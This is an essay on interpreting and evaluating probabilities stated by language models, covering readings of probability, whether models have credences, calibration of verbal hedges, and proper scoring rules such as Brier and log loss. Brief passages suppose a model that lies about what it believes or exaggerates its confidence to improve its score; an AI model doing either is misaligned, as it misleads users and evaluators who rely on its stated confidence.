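Evans and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the sentence "I think the sun is bright today". A listener may take it as a claim about the sun, while an evaluator assesses it as a report about the system. They suggest that if users can't learn to tell the difference, evaluators could treat the sentence as a direct claim about the sun unless the system has clearly disavowed that reading.

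On the chance reading, a stated probability describes how strongly the world tends towards an outcome, and it is accurate if it equals that chance. A fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, whatever anyone thinks about it. This reading suits coins and dice but not settled facts. Suppose a user asks for the year of Marie Curie's birth and the model replies "1867, 70% likely". The year is already fixed, so the chance is 1 if the date is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the chance reading, anyone could tell that the reply was false without knowing when Curie was born. Yet 70% seems a sensible answer from someone who half remembers the date. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Are Language Models Rational?*, noting that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that there is a 99% chance of it.

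The evidence reading handles the date better. On this reading, "70% likely" means that the evidence supports the claim to that degree, as a hazy memory might. The cheese claim is also false on this reading, and the two forecasters can disagree. But we have to specify whose evidence counts. A user with an encyclopedia open has much better evidence about Curie than a model without a search tool, and 70% is far too low given the user's evidence.

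A further problem comes from evidence that the speaker can't interpret. Suppose a detective has a laboratory report in a language she can't read, and she knows that it either nearly proves the suspect guilty or nearly clears him. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, yet she is sure that the degree to which her evidence supports guilt isn't anywhere near 0.5. Lennertz's *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* defends the view that credences are thoughts about evidential probability against cases like this. One could reply that only evidence the detective can use should count. That restriction would matter for language models too, because a model's training data may contain decisive evidence that the model fails to use when answering a question.

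The estimate reading treats 0.7 as an estimate of the claim's truth value, which is 1 or 0. Similarly, someone might estimate that an unfamiliar family has 2.4 children, knowing that the actual number is whole. An estimate is more accurate the closer it is to the actual value, so a 0.7 forecast of rain is off by 0.3 if it rains and by 0.7 if it doesn't. Hofweber and colleagues use this standard for credences. It works for coins, weather and past dates, and an evaluator can apply it without knowing what is going on inside the speaker.

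The weakness of judging a stated probability by its distance from the truth is that this rewards luck. Suppose someone who knows that a coin is fair gives a 90% probability that it will land heads, and it does. That probability is only 0.10 from the truth, while the more sensible 50% would have been 0.50 away.

| Reading | Accurate if the number matches | Fair coin called at 90% heads, lands heads | "1867, 70% likely", and 1867 is right |
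|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | The speaker's credence | Accurate if sincere | Accurate if sincere |
| Chance | The objective chance | 0.40 too high | 0.30 too low |
| Evidence | The support from the speaker's evidence | 0.40 too high | Accurate if the evidence supports 0.7 |
| Estimate | The truth value, 1 or 0 | 0.10 from the truth | 0.30 from the truth |

Ordinary speakers probably don't have exactly one of these readings in mind. For evaluating a model, it seems best to use each reading to ask a different question about the same number. Comparing the number with the speaker's credence tests honesty, comparing it with the evidence tests whether it was reasonable, and comparing it with the claim's truth value tests accuracy. Chance matters mainly because a known chance is usually the best evidence about an event that hasn't happened yet.

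### Close to the truth, or close to the best probability

The lucky caller ended up closer to the truth than someone who said 50%, but further from the best probability available before the toss. Over many tosses, the caller would be off by 0.10 half the time and by 0.90 the other half, for an average distance from the truth of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50. Someone who always said 50% would get the same average. Plain distance therefore can't distinguish the reckless caller from the cautious one, which is one reason why the standard scoring rules square the gap (the Brier loss) or use a logarithm (the log loss).

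Evaluators can avoid the problem of luck by comparing a stated probability with their own best estimate. Evans and colleagues give the example of a claim about the weather in a particular place on a particular day next year, which evaluators could judge from the usual weather there. If it rained on that date in 27 of the past 90 years, their estimate would be 30%. A model that said 35% would score well and one that said 90% would score badly, even if it rained that day. Evaluators could also score the claim immediately instead of waiting a year for the outcome.

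But this verdict is only as good as the evaluators' estimate. If the person who called heads at 90% had noticed that the coin had two heads, 90% was too low, but evaluators who thought the coin was fair would still mark it as much too high. The result of the toss would be a better guide than their opinion. So comparing a single claim with the best available probability makes sense if the evaluators clearly know at least as much as the model, but if they may know less, it is safer to compare many claims with what actually happened.

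When someone can look up a settled fact, the two standards give nearly the same result. The best available probability that Curie was born in 1867 is then close to 1, so 70% is too low by either standard, even if it was reasonable for a model that couldn't check.

### Whether a model has credences to report

On the credence reading, a model's "70% likely" can be accurate only if the model has credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that even if they do, the usual methods may not measure them.

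The argument about what researchers mean works by elimination. The researchers appear to be describing facts, and they support their descriptions with measurements, so the default assumption should be that they mean what they say. They can't just mean token probabilities, because they attribute confidence in claims such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" as well as in claims about which token comes next. They also can't just mean useful numbers extracted from a model, because their stated aim is often to make models honest, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

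This last step is the weakest because it relies on the aims of researchers who work on honesty. Others may use "confidence" only as a label. Terranova and colleagues, for example, define one kind of confidence as the largest of four normalised token probabilities, which doesn't require a mental state. Keeling and Street accept that some attributions may not be literal.

On whether credences exist, they start from the view that credences are mental states that combine with desires to cause behaviour. They allow that a computer could have credences if it had states that played this role. They then consider an inference to the best explanation. Models can navigate an environment that they know only through text and describe its layout afterwards. If degrees of confidence about the environment best explained this ability, we would have good reason to believe that models have them.

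Keeling and Street think this inference is too quick, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. They also consider probes, small programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity must contain information about truth. But desires that happened to correlate with the truth would contain that information too, and even a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

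Newer experiments make it harder to dismiss credences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all the answers.

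For highly capable models, a single hidden number could largely account for both a model's probability answers and its decisions. A number inferred from either one predicted the other, putting the model's responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Using two hidden numbers did not noticeably improve these predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Some philosophers hold that having beliefs just means behaving in a way that those beliefs predict well, and for them this is strong evidence. Keeling and Street are looking for a state that causes the behaviour, and a number that predicts the behaviour might not be such a state. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's apparent beliefs changed while it reasoned about a case. A credence may therefore belong to a model at a particular point in a conversation, and the same model may have different credences in different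 conversations.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence causes it to answer or decline. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing the models to decline. The models tended to decline questions they had answered with low confidence in the first round. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers averaged its internal activity on 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and on 25 it had answered with low confidence, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to the model's activity on other questions made it decline less often, and subtracting the difference made it decline more often.

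This is good evidence that something like confidence affects what a model does, but it isn't proof. Kumaran and colleagues selected the 50 questions by ranking them on the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option of declining. The difference they found may therefore partly reflect a tendency to decline, and changing that tendency would unsurprisingly change how often the model declines.

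Keeling and Street doubt that a model's credences could be measured even if they existed. A model draws its words at random, so "70%" is only one of the figures it might have produced. Counting answers over repeated draws gives results that depend on the sampling settings. There is a natural choice of settings, but nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should equal credences. Token probabilities need a rule that converts them into a credence, and Keeling and Street reject every rule they consider.

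Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words such as "triangle" the remaining 0.08. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50 that he did, but "Sure" means the same thing, and including it gives 0.60. The credence that he did not would then be 0.20, so the two would not sum to 1. Ignoring everything except affirmations and denials gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. But "Probably" also expresses an opinion about the film, and it is unclear how to combine its 12% probability with the degree of confidence it expresses. Rewording the question can change all these figures.

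These arguments show that no single measurement reveals a credence exactly. This is less serious than it sounds, since people, like models, say 70% one day and 75% the next and give probabilities that contradict one another. Smolin and Wilder treat each response as a noisy measurement. They found that the probabilities stated by capable models were fairly good measurements of the number that best predicted the models' overall behaviour. Keeling and Street question whether that number is a credence.

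Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic. They grant from the outset that a model's internal states represent the world, which is itself controversial, and ask what would make some of these states beliefs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant.
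2. What a model's internal states are supposed to do depends on its training.
3. If a model has learned only to predict text, its states are supposed to help with that. An inaccurate picture of the world would be fine as long as it predicted the text well, so none of these states are beliefs.
4. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of what the states are supposed to achieve, and they can then be beliefs. Choosing the training texts for their truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect.
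5. The strength of a belief is the probability that the model assents to the claim, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents.

Training on human ratings rewards answers that the raters believe, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection themselves and point out that human senses, too, may only show us how things appear. The comparison is fair, but raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, so it is hard to say how much of a model's training is about truth.

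The formula for strength of belief is the same division that gave 0.75 in the *Fight Club* example. Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure" because they want to be able to ask whether a model's choice of phrase fits its credence. They couldn't do this if the phrase helped to determine the credence.

Lying is a bigger problem for Hofweber and colleagues. If a credence is just a tendency to say yes, a model that has learned to say yes to a falsehood counts as believing it. They accept that their formula doesn't work for models that can lie, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a stated probability is honest.

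If models had no credences, their stated probabilities could not be honest or dishonest, and the credence reading would make all of them false or empty, but the probabilities could still be accurate. Hofweber and colleagues note that tracks in the snow can teach us about the local wildlife even though the snow has no knowledge. Likewise, a forecasting program without a mind can produce numbers that are close to the truth or fit the evidence well, and people can rely on them.

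Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that models' outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions. On that view, a model that produces the words "70% likely" asserts nothing. But readers would still reasonably take the words as a forecast and plan around it, so evaluators would need to check whether such forecasts were any good.

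### Confidence in words

People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, which evaluators have to translate into numbers. Terranova and colleagues criticise earlier work for giving each phrase a fixed number, such as 0.5 for "probably" and 0.7 for "likely". Researchers can also define the phrases themselves. Kumaran and colleagues had models choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale, so "Almost certain" meant a probability between 0.9 and 1. But a user who sees those words in a chatbot's reply isn't shown that scale.

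The alternative is to measure how people read such phrases. Terranova and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to the ranges that native speakers had marked for each phrase. The distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and whose mean is α/(α + β). If "likely" had α = 7 and β = 3, its mean would be 0.70 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be about 0.14. With α = 70 and β = 30, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be less than 0.05, as one might expect if everyone understood the phrase in the same way. Giving each phrase a single number would hide this difference.

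Readings also varied between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high probabilities to phrases expressing very low certainty, while Japanese speakers gave relatively low ones to phrases expressing high certainty. Terranova and colleagues estimated probabilities for unrated phrases most accurately by averaging the ratings of the most similar phrases, with an average error of 7.5 percentage points. They had asked people how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was, and so had assumed the credence reading. People asked how likely the answer was to be true might have given lower numbers, especially if they distrusted the AI.

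*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a cheaper method that uses language models as raters. One model lists hedging phrases, another writes 20 sentences with each phrase, and evaluator models rate every sentence several times, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. The sentences concern things that nobody can verify, presumably so that the evaluators judge the phrase and not the facts. The scores show how models rate hedges, and they would need checking against human readers before anyone used them to predict what users will understand.

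Once the phrases have numbers attached, researchers can check whether a model's wording matches how often it is right. Terranova and colleagues did this for free-text answers from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The confidence conveyed by the wording differed from the share of correct answers by an average of 49 percentage points. These models were fairly small, and larger ones tended to do better in the multiple-choice tests.

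A model might also use hedges consistently but in a way that people misread, for instance by always using "perhaps" when it is nearly sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used each phrase. They treated a model as more confident in a sentence if fewer of its other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence.

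These averages were fairly stable within a set of questions, where they predicted the model's confidence on new questions with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different phrases tended to be close together, so a change from one hedge to another indicated little about the model's confidence. Most models seemed to rank the phrases in a consistent order, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged answers, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

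The wording carried some information about correctness, since correct answers generally contained phrases that the model used with higher confidence. The same phrase also tended to go with higher confidence on sets of questions where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5 but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This variation is not much use to someone reading a single answer, because "probably" then indicates higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, and the reader may not know which kind they have asked.

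In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and explain its verdicts. The assertiveness of the explanations had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the model's certainty, estimated from the uncertainty scores it gave. When 467 Americans rated how assertive such explanations sounded, their ratings had a correlation of about 0.15 with the model's certainty.

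The survey result understates how closely the wording matches the model's certainty, because GPT-4o had rewritten many of the explanations to sound either more or less assertive while the certainty scores stayed the same. For explanations at the middle level of assertiveness, the correlation was still only about 0.19. These correlations compare the wording with the model's certainty, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

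### "Exactly 72%"

Hedging words can also blur the difference between an improbable claim and a poorly researched one. "It might rain, but I'm not sure" could mean that rain is unlikely or that the speaker has barely looked at the forecast. Evans and colleagues distinguish probabilistic claims from unconfident ones. They imagine a speaker who has considered all the relevant evidence and says God is "exactly 72% likely to exist". The speaker is unsure whether God exists but very sure of the number, and implies that listeners have little reason to consult anyone else. An unconfident speaker would encourage them to look for other sources.

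Suppose two people each say that a drawing pin has a 72% probability of landing point up. One has seen it do so 720 times in 1,000 throws, and the other 18 times in 25. If the next ten throws all land point down, the share of throws landing point up falls to 71% for the first person and 51% for the second. A scoring rule would give both people the same score for any given throw because they stated the same probability, but only the first had enough evidence to be so sure of the figure.

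Someone who says "exactly 72%" with finality also claims that more evidence would hardly change the number. One can test this claim by gathering more evidence. Evans and colleagues would let evaluators penalise a confidently stated probability that is too high or too low as a "negligent falsehood", a statement that an AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They would be more lenient if the system had presented the same number as a rough guess.

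This gives developers a reason to put caveats on everything. Evans and colleagues expect that users would find this irritating and prefer systems that add caveats only to unusually uncertain statements. That may well be right, but users often can't tell which caveats are needed, so their irritation could lead developers to remove useful ones too.

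## Scoring a single stated probability

The two standard scoring rules give each forecast a loss, which is lower for better forecasts:

Brier loss = (p − v)²

Log loss = −ln p if the claim is true, or −ln(1 − p) if it is false

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950, and I. J. Good described log loss in 1952. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the speaker gave to the actual outcome. A model that gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 70% also gives a 30% probability to its being false, so its log loss is −ln 0.7 if the claim is true and −ln 0.3 if it is false.

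| Stated probability | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Log loss if true | Log loss if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Under both rules, a speaker who raises a stated probability from 90% to 99% gains little if the claim is true and loses much more if it is false. The rules differ most at the extremes. A false claim stated at 100% has a Brier loss of 1, the maximum, but an infinite log loss.

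Published scores follow several conventions. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, so that a 50% forecast has a loss of exactly one bit. Others reverse the sign and report rewards instead of losses. Brier's original formula also added the squared gap for the opposite answer, which doubles the loss for a yes-or-no claim.

### Why an honest report has the lowest expected loss

Suppose a speaker with credence c is deciding what probability p to state. As far as the speaker can tell, the claim is true with probability c, so its expected Brier loss is

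c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p²

Multiplying this out gives p² − 2cp + c, which is the same as

(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The second term does not depend on p. The first term is zero when p = c and positive otherwise. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the speaker states its actual credence. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Log loss is strictly proper too. The expected loss is −c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − c)/(p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below c and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = c.

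The absolute gap |p − v| is not a proper score. Its expected value is c(1 − p) + (1 − c)p, or c + (1 − 2c)p, which is a straight line in p. With a credence of 0.7, the line is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so someone who is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty.

| Expected loss with a credence of 0.7 | State 70% | State 90% | State 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
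| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.76 | Infinite |
| Absolute gap | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has absolute gaps of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which sum to 4/3. A person who gives each colour a probability of zero has gaps of 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. The second person therefore scores better whichever ball is drawn, despite ruling out every possible result. Squaring the gaps reverses the order, with totals of 2/3 for the first person and 1 for the second.

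A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of a score that is 1 if the answer with the highest stated probability is right and 0 otherwise. This is percentage accuracy, and an examiner who looks only at the city and ignores the number beside it marks this way. A speaker who is 70% sure gains nothing by stating 40%, but can expect the same score from stating 99% as from stating 70%.

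Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, give the usual reason for requiring a measure of accuracy to be strictly proper, which is that other rules make the aim of being accurate self-defeating. For example, someone who is 70% sure of rain and wants to minimise the absolute gap between their probability and the outcome would expect to do better by becoming certain of rain, without having learned anything about the weather.

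Levinstein agrees that this would be odd but doubts that it follows from the idea of accuracy alone. The absolute gap is one of the most obvious measures of distance, and it always shrinks as a probability moves towards the truth. Lewis and Fallis also mention Kevin Blackwell and Daniel Drucker's objection that someone who realises they misjudged some evidence last week ought to change their credence now, even without new evidence, which strict propriety seems to forbid.

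The case for strict propriety is simpler when the goal is to evaluate language models. If exaggerating its probabilities improves a model's score, a good score might only mean that the model exaggerates.

### The general form of a proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one general formula produces them all. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy found it in 1956 for questions with a finite number of answers, and later authors extended it. Leonard Savage's 1971 version is the best known. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and state it in terms of rewards, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs.

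Take any function G, defined for probabilities from 0 to 1, whose graph is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Write G′(p) for its slope at p. Then define the losses as

Loss if true = −G(p) − (1 − p)G′(p)

Loss if false = −G(p) + pG′(p)

With G(p) = p² − p, the slope is 2p − 1, and the two losses simplify to (1 − p)² and p², which is Brier loss. With G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), they simplify to −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which is log loss.

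To see why the recipe works, multiply the first loss by c and the second by 1 − c and add them. The speaker's expected loss comes to

−[G(p) + G′(p)(c − p)]

The expression in brackets is the height at c of the line tangent to the curve at p. A bowl-shaped curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point where they touch. So this height is greatest, and the expected loss lowest, when p = c.

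For the Brier loss example in the table, the curve's height at 0.7 is −0.21. The line that touches the curve at 0.9 has a slope of 0.8 and a height of −0.09 there, so its height at 0.7 is −0.09 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the extra loss that a speaker with a credence of 0.7 expects from stating 90% instead of 70%.

If part of the graph of G is straight, the same line touches it at many points, and the speaker has no reason to choose between the probabilities at those points. For percentage accuracy, the graph is two straight lines that form a V, so stating 70% and stating 99% do equally well.

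Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every strictly proper rule has this form, provided its losses are finite except perhaps when a speaker gives the truth a probability of zero. Under all such rules, as the stated probability rises, the loss decreases if the claim is true and increases if it is false.

Some strictly proper rules are poor measures of accuracy. Lewis and Fallis describe one that uses the full Brier loss for "squirrels eat nuts" but multiplies the loss for every other claim by a millionth. An honest report still minimises the expected loss, but the total barely reflects how accurate someone is on other subjects.

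### How proper rules disagree

All strictly proper rules rank two forecasts of a single yes-or-no claim in the same order, because the forecast closer to the truth value always has the lower loss. Their rankings can differ when the forecasts cover two or more claims.

Suppose two models each make two false claims. One states them with 99% and 50% confidence, and the other states both with 80%.

| Two false claims | Total Brier loss | Total log loss |
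|---|---|---|
| 99% and 50% | 0.98 + 0.25 = 1.23 | 4.61 + 0.69 = 5.30 |
| 80% and 80% | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 | 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22 |

The first model does slightly better on Brier loss and much worse on log loss. Raising the confidence of one false claim from 80% to 99% adds 0.34 to the Brier loss, and lowering the confidence of the other from 80% to 50% subtracts 0.39. The same changes add 3.00 to the log loss and subtract 0.92.

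Neither verdict is obviously wrong. Someone who relied on the 99% claim may have taken no precautions, but someone who acted on every claim given at least 80% would have acted on two falsehoods instead of one.

When a question has three or more possible answers, Brier loss and log loss can rank two models differently on that single question. The many-answer Brier loss adds up the squared gaps for all the answers, while log loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Suppose the first of three answers is true. One model gives the answers 40%, 60% and 0%, and another gives them 36%, 32% and 32%. The first model has the lower log loss (0.92 against 1.02) because it gave the true answer a higher probability. But it has the higher Brier loss (0.72 against 0.61) because it put 60% on a single wrong answer.

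*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* concludes that log scoring is the best of the three when the order in which forecasters finish is important. (The quadratic rule is the Brier rule. The spherical rule divides the probability of the true answer by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, and subtracts the result from 1.)

### The elimination objection

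Lewis and Fallis think the many-answer Brier loss sometimes rises when a person's probabilities have improved. They imagine a detective who knows that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder. Tom did it, but she gives the three men probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. She then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two. She should still consider Dick three times as likely as Tom, so her new probabilities are 1/4, 3/4 and 0.

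It seems obvious that she is closer to the truth, since she has ruled out an innocent man and become more confident that Tom is guilty. But her Brier loss has gone up:

| Contribution to Brier loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tom (guilty) | (6/7)² = 0.735 | (3/4)² = 0.5625 |
| Dick | (3/7)² = 0.184 | (3/4)² = 0.5625 |
| Harry | (3/7)² = 0.184 | 0 |
| Total | 1.10 | 1.125 |

The increase for Dick outweighs the improvements for the other two. Log loss falls from 1.95 to 1.39, and the spherical rule's loss falls too.

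The problem gets worse with a longer list of suspects. If each innocent suspect is three times as likely as the murderer and n of them remain, the Brier loss is 9n(n + 1)/(3n + 1)². This is 1.03 with ten innocent suspects, 1.05 with five and 1.125 with one, then drops to zero when only the murderer is left. A detective who cleared them one at a time would appear to become less accurate until the last step. Lewis and Fallis find this hard to accept because scientists make much of their progress by eliminating false hypotheses, and rarely eliminate all of them.

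The example is consistent with the proof that Brier loss is strictly proper, because that proof is about expected loss, and the detective should expect the evidence to help. Using her new probabilities, she would expect a loss of 0.67 from her old ones and 0.375 from the new ones, mainly because she thinks Dick is probably guilty. Lewis and Fallis ask instead whether someone who knows that Tom did it should say the detective's beliefs have become more accurate.

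Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, answers that true evidence can mislead. Suppose it is Monday, and someone thinks it is either Monday or Tuesday. They also believe many false claims of the form "If it is Monday, then the shop is shut". If they learn that it isn't Tuesday, they will infer that the shop is shut, along with many other falsehoods.

Dunn also constructs a case with probabilities, in which someone assigns 0.20, 0.81 and 0.81 to three true claims, A, B and C. Most of their credence is on the possibility that A is false and the other two are true. Learning that A is true eliminates that possibility and leaves probabilities of 1, 0.03 and 0.03. The person now knows one truth but is nearly sure that the other two are false, which doesn't seem like an improvement.

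Lewis and Fallis reply that this case is about truthlikeness, since the eliminated possibility was false but close to the truth. Truthlikeness doesn't matter in the murder case, because "Harry did it" is no closer to "Tom did it" than "Dick did it" is. Their reply seems right, so Dunn's first answer shows only that elimination doesn't always help.

His second answer applies directly to the murder. Being very confident in one falsehood is a worse mistake than spreading the same confidence over several. Someone certain that Dick did it would be further from the truth than someone torn between Dick and Harry, even though both had ruled out Tom. The evidence about Harry moved the detective towards the worse mistake.

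Lewis and Fallis grant that concentrating credence on one false answer can make things worse when nothing compensates for it. But here the probability of the truth has also risen, by the same factor as Dick's, and they think that should be enough to compensate. Dunn thinks proper rules just set different limits on confidence in a single falsehood.

How to compare these changes is disputed. Tom's probability rose by about 11 percentage points and Dick's by 32, although both rose by three quarters of their starting values. Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* shows that Brier loss never increases if the true answer gains at least as many percentage points as each false answer. For instance, if the detective had divided Harry's 3/7 equally between the other two, her loss would have fallen from 1.10 to 0.83. But an equal split would break the standard rule for learning from evidence,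 which keeps the ratios between the remaining answers fixed.

Park argues against using ratios with an example involving a lottery ticket and a card drawn from an ordinary pack. The lottery is held only if the card is a heart. In fact, the card is a heart and the ticket wins, but someone who doesn't know this learns only that the card isn't black. If the ticket had a 1 in 2 chance of winning a lottery that was held, learning this lowers the person's Brier loss from 1.09 to 0.88. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, the loss rises from 1.37 to 1.49. Log loss improves by the same amount in both cases, but Park thinks it reasonable that whether the person has become more accurate should depend on how specific the truth is.

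Changing to log loss avoids the objection only if the evaluator scores the question as a whole. Suppose Tom is guilty, and the evaluator instead scores "Tom did it", "Dick did it" and "Harry did it" as three separate claims and adds up their log losses. When a detective moves from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), the total loss rises from 3.80 to 3.89.

Lewis and Fallis prove that this happens with every rule that is continuous and strictly proper, adds up the losses for separate claims, and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where someone gives the truth no probability at all. Strict propriety requires the loss at 50% to be less than the average of the best and worst possible losses, since otherwise a person who was 50% sure would do as well by claiming certainty. Moving from two false answers at 50% each to one at 100% and the other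 at 0% therefore increases the total loss, and it still does if the truth starts with a very small probability.

The objection does not affect a single yes-or-no claim, because ruling out the false answer leaves only the true one. When there are more possible answers, its force depends on what the loss is meant to measure. If the detective arrests anyone she considers at least 60% likely to be guilty, the evidence about Harry leads her to arrest an innocent man, so a loss that rises at that point is useful. But she also has only one more suspect to clear before she finds the murderer. Brier loss reflects the risk of a wrongful arrest, while log loss reflects her progress, so someone who wants to track an investigation has good reason to prefer log loss.

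### Should only the probability of the truth count?

McCutcheon argues in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that log loss is the only serious candidate. The main argument relies on a 1966 theorem by Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and H. Edward Massengill. When a question has three or more possible answers, log loss and its multiples are the only strictly proper rules that depend only on the probability given to the true answer.

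To prove this, suppose that the loss is a smooth function f of that probability, and that a speaker has credences c₁, c₂ and c₃ in the three answers. Starting from an honest report, moving a tiny amount of probability between the first two answers, in either direction, must not reduce the expected loss. This requires c₁f′(c₁) = c₂f′(c₂). Since this must hold for all credences, cf′(c) is constant, so f must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With two answers, the condition only relates c to 1 − c, so Brier loss and many other rules also satisfy it. McCutcheon proves the theorem without assuming that f is smooth.

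An example from McCutcheon bears on whether a loss should ignore the probabilities of the wrong answers. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives "tails and a six" 0.1 and "tails and no six" 0.2, while Beatrice gives each 0.15. The coin lands heads. Amy's many-answer Brier loss is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about the die, which was never rolled. Their log losses are equal because log loss depends only on the probability each gave to heads.

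Another advantage of log loss is that the total score doesn't depend on how an evaluator divides up a question. Suppose it rains in both New York and Tokyo, and we treat the two events as independent. One forecaster had given each a probability of 1/2, and another had given New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5.

| Scoring method | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss, each city separately, added up | 0.50 | 0.48 |
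| Brier loss, four combinations of weather | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Log loss, either way | 1.39 | 1.32 |

With Brier loss, the winner depends on whether the evaluator treats the weather as two questions or one. Log loss gives the same totals either way, because the probability of both events is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the events aren't independent, the second probability must be conditional on the first result. This consistency is an advantage for scoring long answers, where the facts don't determine how finely to split a statement into claims.

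Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Suppose two models each give a 50% probability to 1867, the correct year of Marie Curie's birth. The first puts the remaining 50% on 1868, and the second puts it on 1967. They have the same log loss and the same many-answer Brier loss, although the first model's wrong answer is off by one year and the second's by 100.

Gneiting and Raftery discuss a rule for such cases called the continuous ranked probability score. Applied to years, it adds up the Brier losses for the claims "born by 1866", "born by 1867", "born by 1868" and so on. The first model has a loss only on "born by 1867", to which it gives 50%, so its total is 0.25. The second gives 50% to a hundred true claims, for a total of 25. This rule is better for dates and quantities, but it works only when the answers have a natural order.

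For a single yes-or-no claim, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers add up to 1, so every scoring rule depends only on the probability given to the right answer. Choosing between Brier and log loss therefore requires some other reason.

### Should penalties have a limit?

People usually object to log loss because a single false claim at 100% makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Shuford and his colleagues admired the rule but asked how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. Reinhard Selten, an economist who favoured the Brier rule, complained that log scoring treats it as an "unforgivable sin" to call something impossible when it is only extremely improbable.

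McCutcheon thinks the penalty is deserved, because someone who gave the truth a probability of zero would in theory accept any bet against it and keep losing. Speakers can also avoid it easily, since giving the truth even a one-in-a-trillion chance brings a penalty of only about 40 bits, or 28 in the natural logarithms used here.

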